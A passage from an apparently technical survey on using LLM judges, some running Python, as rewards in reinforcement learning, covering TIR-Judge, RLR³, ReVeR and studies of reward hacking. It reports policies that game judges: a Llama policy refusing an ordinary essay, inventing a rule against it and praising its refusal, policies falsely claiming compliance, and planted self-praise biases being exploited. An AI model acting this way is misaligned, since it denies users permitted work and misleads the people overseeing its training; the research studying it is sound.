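*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIR-Judge, a judge model that can run code before it gives a verdict. The paper illustrates this with a user's request for a poem of at least 350 words about eucalyptus trees. One judge model reads the poem, puts its length at 392 words and accepts it. Another writes a line of Python that splits the poem at spaces and counts the pieces, gets 321 and rejects it.

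TIR-Judge writes its code after seeing an answer and only for that answer, whereas a fixed checker built before training has to work for every answer to its prompt. It reasons in words, writes a short program, reads the output, and repeats these steps if needed. It can score one answer from 1 to 10 (pointwise judging), choose between two answers (pairwise), or pick the best of several (listwise). GRPO can use the pointwise scores directly as rewards.

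In another example, the user asks for a letter written in capitals with at least 40 O's. TIR-Judge counts 58 in the first answer and 60 in the second, finds lower-case letters in the second, and chooses the first. Qwen3-8B, the model TIR-Judge started from, counts by reading, gets 23 and 20, and chooses the second answer for having more.

### Training the judge

Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge on 26,361 examples in which one answer was known to be better. About 30% were maths problems, 25% programming, 14% other reasoning, and 12% instructions with checkable constraints. The remaining 19% covered general helpfulness and safety. For many of the checkable instructions, programs had labelled the better answer, so the judge was partly learning to rebuild checks that already existed as code.

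The reward has three parts:

- **Correctness:** the judge prefers the better answer. In pointwise judging, it has to give that answer a strictly higher score.
- **Format:** the verdict and any code appear inside the required markers. On helpfulness and safety prompts, the judge must also reach its verdict without running code.
- **Tool use:** every program runs without an error, and there are no more than three.

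A judgment that satisfies all three earns 1, a correct verdict that fails on format or tool use earns 0.1, and a wrong verdict earns 0. The training algorithm is a variant of GRPO with the same formula for advantages. If four judgments in a group of eight earn 1, two earn 0.1 and two earn 0, their advantages are +1.00, −0.89 and −1.10 respectively. Training therefore discourages a correct verdict with a crashed program almost as strongly as a wrong verdict.

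The rule against code on helpfulness prompts means that the researchers decided where code was worth running, rather than leaving that to the judge. Ruth's condolence note doesn't fit this division well, because the judge has to check its word count as well as its warmth. If it had been labeled as general helpfulness in the training data, the judge would have lost 90% of its reward for using code to count the words.

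The team trained the model in two ways. For TIR-Judge-Distill, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the examples with code, and the model learned to imitate about 10,000 of Gemini's correct judgments before reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge-Zero used no teacher model. After a round of reinforcement learning, the team sampled four judgments per prompt and discarded those with wrong verdicts or faulty code. It kept the remaining judgment with the fewest tool calls for each prompt, fine-tuned the original model on those judgments, and began another round.

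Neither version is clearly better. In pointwise judging, Zero beat Distill on all six main benchmarks at 4 billion parameters but lost on five of the six at 8 billion. Xu and colleagues estimate that training the larger model cost about $690 without the teacher and $340 with it.

### Where running code helped

The paper reports gains over judges that reason only in text of up to 6.4% in pointwise judging and 7.7% in pairwise judging, without tying either figure to a particular benchmark. The pairwise results for individual benchmarks vary widely. In this table, the first column of scores gives the best result among five text-only judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

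| Benchmark | Best small text-only judge | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with Python, untrained | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, checkable instructions | 63.9 | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| PPE, maths | 91.2 | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| PPE, science (GPQA) | 62.6 | 57.3 | 56.0 | 58.5 |
| IFBench (for judges) | 60.1 | 61.3 | 52.5 | 68.9 |
| CodeJudgeBench | 63.4 | 60.8 | 54.9 | 69.3 |
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 89.1 |
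| RM-Bench | 73.9 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 83.7 |
| JudgeBench | 67.7 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 72.0 |

PPE contains right and wrong answers to existing benchmarks. The IFBench in this table tests judges and is separate from the benchmark of the same name that Pyatkin and colleagues built to test policies.

TIR-Judge had its largest lead, 17 points, on tasks where a short program can check whether a response follows the instructions. It was four points behind the best text-only judge on GPQA's science questions.

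Access to Python helped the untrained Qwen3-8B with maths but lowered its score on all five of the other benchmarks outside PPE. In pointwise judging, its IFBench score fell from 55.9 to 27.1. A judge scoring at random would get about 50, because a tie earns half credit, so the model probably often failed to return a score. Xu and colleagues describe this problem in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sometimes kept calling the tool until it reached the limit.

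Some of TIR-Judge's lead over the other judges may come from a newer starting model and different training data. The team trained the same model on the same data without code execution to isolate the effect of code. The version with code did better on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only version did slightly better on RM-Bench's chat and safety categories.

Python also can't supply facts the judge lacks. On RewardBench 2, TIR-Judge-Zero averaged 73.4, or 96% of the score of Claude Opus 4, a much larger model. It scored 9 points higher than Opus 4 on maths but 18 points lower on factual accuracy (64.8 against 82.7).

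Xu and colleagues used TIR-Judge to pick the best of several answers from existing models, and left training a policy against it to future work. Qwen2.5-72B satisfied 446 of IFEval's 541 prompts at the first attempt, 454 when a text-only judge chose among its answers, and 476 when the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero compared them in pairs. This shows that the judge can recognise better answers, but the model that wrote them wasn't trained against the judge, so it couldn't learn the judge's weaknesses.

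### Extracting a value before checking it

Yu and colleagues did train policies, using a system called RLR³ that reverses the order. The model first extracts a value, and a fixed rule then determines the verdict. Suppose the policy is asked when a train in a photographed timetable leaves, and it answers "a quarter past six in the evening". A program that looks for "18:15" would reject this answer. In RLR³, the model converts the phrase to 18:15, and a rule for comparing times accepts it.

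The extracting model receives the question, the answer and a description of what to extract, but not the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of reporting what the policy wrote. The system also hides the image, because a model with access to the timetable might fill in a time that the policy never gave. The system applied this method to about 61% of the criteria used to train and test the scoring model, and the same model judged the rest directly.

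Yu and colleagues mainly compare RLR³ with ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which checks only the final answer. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that reads images and text, on three datasets. The model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks before training. Depending on the dataset, its average rose to 76.4–77.4 with the ordinary reward and 77.7–78.2 with RLR³.

This gain of 0.8 to 1.7 points can't all be credited to extracting values, because RLR³ also adds criteria and combines their scores differently. The team also used the same 15 benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint for each method, which probably made both sets of scores higher than they would be on new tests.

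A separate test of the scoring model gives more direct evidence. When the team removed the fixed rules and had the model judge every criterion itself, its accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed. But it more often gave undeserved credit to answers that never reached a conclusion and to answers written to fool it. Showing the model the correct values had a similar effect. A test on ordinary answers alone would have missed the main benefit of the rules.

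The rules still depend on what the model extracts. After training, it extracted the right value for 96.3% of the checkable criteria, judged by the votes of several frontier models, but scored every criterion correctly for only 87.3% of answers. Failing one essential criterion sets the whole reward to zero, so a single wrong extraction on such a criterion can give a good answer no reward.

### ReVeR: a rubric first, then code where it helps

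*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes ReVeR, in which one model writes a rubric and another judges each answer against it. The rubric writer has 4 billion parameters and works from the prompt alone, before any answer exists. It labels each criterion as a hard rule, which the judge scores 0 or 1, or a principle, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. The judge can run up to three Python programs per answer. Its instructions allow code for counting, arithmetic and exact matching, but forbid it for qualities such as tone, relevance and creativity.

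The reward is

S = h + p/101

where h is the number of hard rules the answer satisfies and p is its average score on the principles. Since p/101 is always less than 1, satisfying one more hard rule outweighs any difference in quality. Suppose the hard rules for Ruth's note cover its length, Henry's name and the absence of religion, and the only principle is warmth. An eloquent note of 150 words with a warmth score of 90 gets 2 + 90/101 = 2.89. A plainer note of 100 words with a warmth score of 70 gets 3 + 70/101 = 3.69.

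Under Weng and colleagues' formula, the eloquent note could win if the prompt had enough other constraints, but under ReVeR it never can. Unlike a gate, the formula also ranks answers that all break a rule. The drawback is that no amount of quality can make up for breaking a hard rule in the rubric, even when the rule is a mistake.

ReVeR's main comparison is with Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, text-only systems with 8 billion parameters that compare answers in pairs. Across 11 sets of answer pairs, ReVeR chose the better answer 68.1% of the time, against 66.3% for Rubric-ARM. Further training of the rubric writer raised ReVeR's score to 69.1%. On the checkable instructions from PPE, ReVeR reached 83.3%, about the same as the 83.0% reported for TIR-Judge.

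Liu and Wang then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using each system as the reward. MulDimIF is another test of instruction following. The last two columns give the share of MulDimIF's capitalisation constraints that the policy broke, and the number of its 541 IFEval answers that ended by claiming to have followed the instructions:

| Reward | IFEval (strict) | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | Capitalisation failures | Claims of compliance |
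|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.1 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.1 | 4% | 1 |
| Rubric-RM | 75.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 34% | 1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 63.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 55.6 | 63% | 56 |
| ReVeR | 76.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 7% | 2 |
| ReVeR, rubric writer trained further | 76.0 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 4% | 2 |

The policy trained on Rubric-ARM's verdicts did best on Arena-Hard's general requests, though most of its gain disappears after adjusting for style. It also learned to add remarks about how well it had followed the instructions, and these remarks often broke the instructions. Its IFEval score is 12 points higher under the loose check, which can skip an answer's first or last line. A judge that only reads an answer may believe its claim to be under a word limit, but a judge that runs code can check the claim by counting the words.

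The systems differ in more than their access to Python, and Liu and Wang don't test ReVeR's judge without it. The policy trained with Rubric-RM shows that a text-only judge doesn't always lead to false claims of compliance. The capitalisation failures are stronger evidence that code helps, since they rose sharply under both text-only systems and hardly at all under ReVeR. However, ReVeR brought no improvement on general requests before its rubric writer had further training.

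### Cost and consistency

All three designs need a model to read every answer, while judge code written in advance needs no model calls during scoring. Xu and colleagues report that TIR-Judge is faster than comparable text-only judges because its training favours short reasoning and few tool calls. The large model that taught ReVeR's judge wrote a median of 3,100 tokens per judgment. If the small judge writes as much, scoring six answers to each of the 21,627 training prompts takes about 400 million tokens.

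The results are also less consistent. Python returns the same count each time it runs the same code, but the model can write code that counts something else the next time it judges the answer. When Liu and Wang had ReVeR judge each answer five times and averaged the scores, its accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.5%.

This matters for GRPO because a fixed checker applies the same definition to every answer in a group. If it counts the greeting in Ruth's note, it counts the greeting in every note. A judge that writes new code for each note might count the greeting in one but not in another, which could reverse their ranking.

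Developers can also test fixed judge code before training, whereas code written during judging has to work the first time or be repaired within the call limit. A program failed in 17.2% of the judgments that ReVeR's judge learned from. TIR-Judge did better, with syntax errors in 1.2% of cases for Zero and 3.65% for Distill. In the poem example, the judge also had to copy the poem into its program. If it dropped a line, Python would accurately count the incomplete copy instead of the original poem.

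### Checks that nobody could write in advance

A judge that writes code while judging can check what the answer contains. One user in Liu and Wang's tests asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. One answer used a rate of 3% a year and gave $336,960.71. The correct figure at that rate is $291,271.50, and ReVeR's judge marked the calculation wrong. Someone writing a checker before training couldn't have known which interest rate an answer would use.

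The same flexibility helps with limits on one part of an article, which Weng and colleagues left to a judge without code. A judge with Python can read the article to find the conclusion, then count its sentences exactly. It can also accept an English essay that contains Chinese characters only because it names a Chinese poet.

Running code doesn't help with a requirement that the judge leaves out of its rubric. ReVeR's rubrics matched only 47.2% of the criteria that experts wrote for instruction-following prompts. The match fell to 39.2% after the rubric writer was trained further, even though ReVeR's verdicts on those prompts became slightly more accurate. The lost criteria included some that a program could easily check, such as writing entirely in capital letters.

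Code also doesn't improve the judgments that still depend on reading. When two answers satisfied the same number of hard rules, ReVeR's scores for the principles favoured the better answer only 58% to 59% of the time. The choice between two notes to Ruth that both met her colleague's limits would depend on those scores.

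## Judge models as the reward, and how they fail under training

The comparisons so far mostly treat a strong judge model as the standard for code to match. Much of the evidence for that standard comes from tests on fixed answers. A judge that does well on those tests can still be a poor reward once a policy learns to exploit its mistakes.

### Training against copies of a stronger judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to observe this. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model whose scores stand in for true quality. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the team used about 164,000 of these scores to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to score the same way.

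Some of these smaller judges give only a score. The others, the reasoning judges, first write out their thinking. They learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores, and then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the gold judge's score and ŝ is the smaller judge's. A score that is three points off still earns 0.89, while an invalid one earns −1. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their verdicts in the right format.

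The team then used the judges to train three policies, including Llama-3.1-8B, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. They scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts with both gpt-oss-120b and the judge used in training.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point didn't help at any of the four strengths the team tested.

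With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising. The table compares these outcomes with each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Outcome for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
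| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.94 | High gold scores |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.34 | High gold scores |

A judge's agreement on fixed answers barely predicts the outcome of training. The judge with the highest agreement led to hacking, and two judges with almost identical agreement led to opposite results. The amount of reasoning also mattered. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens before its verdict led to worse hacking than one that wrote 200. The judges in the last two rows learned from much longer reasoning, averaging about 980 tokens for the 8-billion-parameter judge. Running the reasoning judges took 32 GPUs, as many as training the policy.

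### High scores for refusing to answer

The gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to fool the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, too. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the Llama policy refused, invented a rule that forbade such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge accepted the invented rule and gave the answer a 9. The policy used the same strategy in all 100 answers the team inspected.

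The judge's instructions already included a warning about answers written to win a high score. The team rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still gave high scores to answers that used it.

The same approach also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, which compares each answer with one from a baseline model. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored lower on the harder technical prompts, at 39.1%, and the policies trained from the two Qwen models didn't reach the same level. A policy trained with a reasoning judge that compares answers in pairs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. One of its methods was to add requirements that its own answer met to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

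A judge trained to imitate another judge's reasoning likely also copies its blind spots, so the policy learns to exploit them without ever being scored by the original judge. This would explain why policies trained against judges that learned without imitation fooled only the judge used in training.

The result also shows a weakness in a common test for reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a widening gap between their scores as the sign of hacking. A fixed bias in either judge can't widen the gap, so the test is better than a single comparison. But Llama's refusals earned top scores from both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b, so the test would have shown little gap. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that its stronger judge isn't ground truth.

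A simple program might not catch the refusals either. The user had asked for at least 350 words, and a word counter would count the invented rule and the self-praise toward that minimum.

### Planting a bias to see when the policy finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one. In their system, CHERRL, the reward is

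R = J + 0.5·b

where J is an ordinary judge's score and b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The feature was one of four: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a set format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each of them on VerIF's training prompts and on HealthBench, making eight runs. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus had clearly pulled R away from J and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

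| Training prompts | Planted preference | Hacking starts at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Set format | never | |
| VerIF | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerIF | Set format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerIF | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerIF | Blessing phrases | never | |

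The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones contained a blessing, the ratio would be (0.2/0.8) / (0.1/0.9) = 2.25. On both sets of prompts, hacking started earlier when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that early training makes good answers more common, along with the features they tend to contain. Self-praise was more typical of bad answers, so the policy took longer to learn that it raised the reward. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when the team changed the size of the bonus.

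On this account, a judge that overrates kind wishes would be especially risky for Ruth's condolence note, because good answers already contain them.

Hacking also undid the benefits of training. Training with the ordinary judge alone raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but adding a bonus for self-praise to the reward brought the score down to 36.1. On VerIF's prompts, the same bonus lowered the score on IFBench, which uses programs to check responses, from 31.7 to 23.7. But the score on Arena-Hard, which uses a judge model, was 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3.

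Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches the training logs for hacking without seeing how the reward splits into J and b. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, and measures the change. It detected hacking in all six affected runs, with an average timing error of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six.

A planted bonus worth half a point is probably larger and cleaner than most natural biases, so the start times don't apply to ordinary judges. They may apply better to judge code, because a keyword function that adds half a point for certain words would give the policy much the same incentive as the planted preference for words.

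### Stronger judges and incomplete rubrics

Judges also make mistakes that nobody planted. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in rewards, compared a weak judge with a panel of frontier models. The judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of scientific ones, but wrongly rejected only 6.8% and 4.4%. During training with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%, a trend that didn't appear with a strong judge.

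A stronger judge doesn't make up for what a rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. *Checking the Checkers* reports that even after training with a strong judge, judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

### When answers tie

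A reward can fail without any hacking if it gives the same score to answers of different quality. Suppose the policy writes eight notes to Ruth, and a judge marks each of four criteria as met or not. One note scores 1, five score 0.75 and two score 0.5. Of the 28 pairs, 11 are tied. GRPO gives the five notes at 0.75 the same advantage, even if one is far better written. If all eight tie, the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

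*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measured how often a judge's scores tie while training two small policies on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b as the judge. When the judge gave a true-or-false verdict on each criterion, 26% to 38% of the pairs tied, and in 3% to 8% of the groups all the scores were the same.

When the judge instead rated each criterion from 0 to 10, ties became rarer in all eight settings. The ratings also produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with gpt-oss-20b. Measured against three stronger models, gpt-oss-20b's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, yet the verdicts usually trained a slightly worse policy. The two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because a rating that is one point off counts as 90% right, while a verdict can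 only be right or wrong.

More tied scores don't always lead to a worse policy. When gpt-oss-20b gave verdicts without any explanation, all responses got the same score in 38.8% of one policy's medical groups, compared with 6.2% when it wrote an explanation first. The policy still did as well on both medical benchmarks (0.262 against 0.261, and 0.323 against 0.321), possibly because enough groups had varied scores for it to learn from.

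Pass/fail code has the same weakness. If each note meets the word limit with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a checker gives all eight the same score is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

This is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when it is 0.9 and 78% when it is 0.97. For a hard constraint, that does little harm, because a policy that nearly always meets the limit has little left to learn about it. With a proxy, the signal can disappear too soon. Once every note contains four words from the warmth list, the function can't distinguish a warm note from a cold one.

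Code can return finer scores, such as the number of words over the limit, but that count only distinguishes between notes that fail. A judge model's ratings can also distinguish between notes that all pass, though some of the differences may be noise.

### How much the size of the judge matters

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Most of their judges don't write a verdict. Instead, a small classifier called a probe reads the model's internal activations and estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. The team trained the probes on GPT-4o's verdicts, which cost about $2.43 for the probe that did best. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on science questions with each judge, and GPT-4o scored the resulting policies:

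| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (F1) | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 0.232 |
| 0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Larger probes agreed with GPT-4o more often, but the 1.7-billion-parameter probe trained the best policy, and the 8-billion-parameter probe, which was the most accurate, trained the worst. Xie and colleagues think the larger probes scored most of the policy's answers near the limit, which left little variation for GRPO to use. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe needed 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 hours for the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote its verdicts. Total training time fell by much less, from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because judging ran in parallel.

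This weakens the argument for using judge code to save compute. A program still takes less compute to run, but a small probe can score meaning directly, without a list of warm words. However, the experiment covers one policy and one kind of question, and GPT-4o supplied both the training labels and the final scores. People on the research team, who didn't know which model had written which answer, preferred the trained policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions. That supports the claim that training improved the policy, but not the ranking of the judges.

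### Fixing a program and fixing a judge

When a program rewards a bad answer, such as the four apologies, a developer can patch the program and rerun it on saved answers to see which other scores changed. Liu and colleagues couldn't do this with gpt-oss-120b. They could only reword its instructions and try again, which didn't work.

The gaps in a program are easier to list than those in a judge model, but only if someone reads the code. Systems that write new functions for each prompt produce more code than most teams would check by hand. Testing can find some of the gaps before training, as Zhang's audit did.

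No such list exists for a judge model's gaps. Wang and colleagues knew what to look for because they had planted the biases themselves, and in two of the eight runs the policy never learned to exploit the bias. A training run without visible hacking therefore doesn't show that the judge is sound. The same is true of a program, but people can read its code to look for gaps.

Exploits of code also tend to be easy for other scorers to detect. For example, three judge models easily caught DeepSeek V4 Pro's list of five numbers. But when Llama learned refusals from a 4-billion-parameter judge, two much larger judges failed to detect the problem. A judge model is therefore a useful check on a policy trained with code, but a weaker one on a policy trained with another judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people found the problem by reading the answers.
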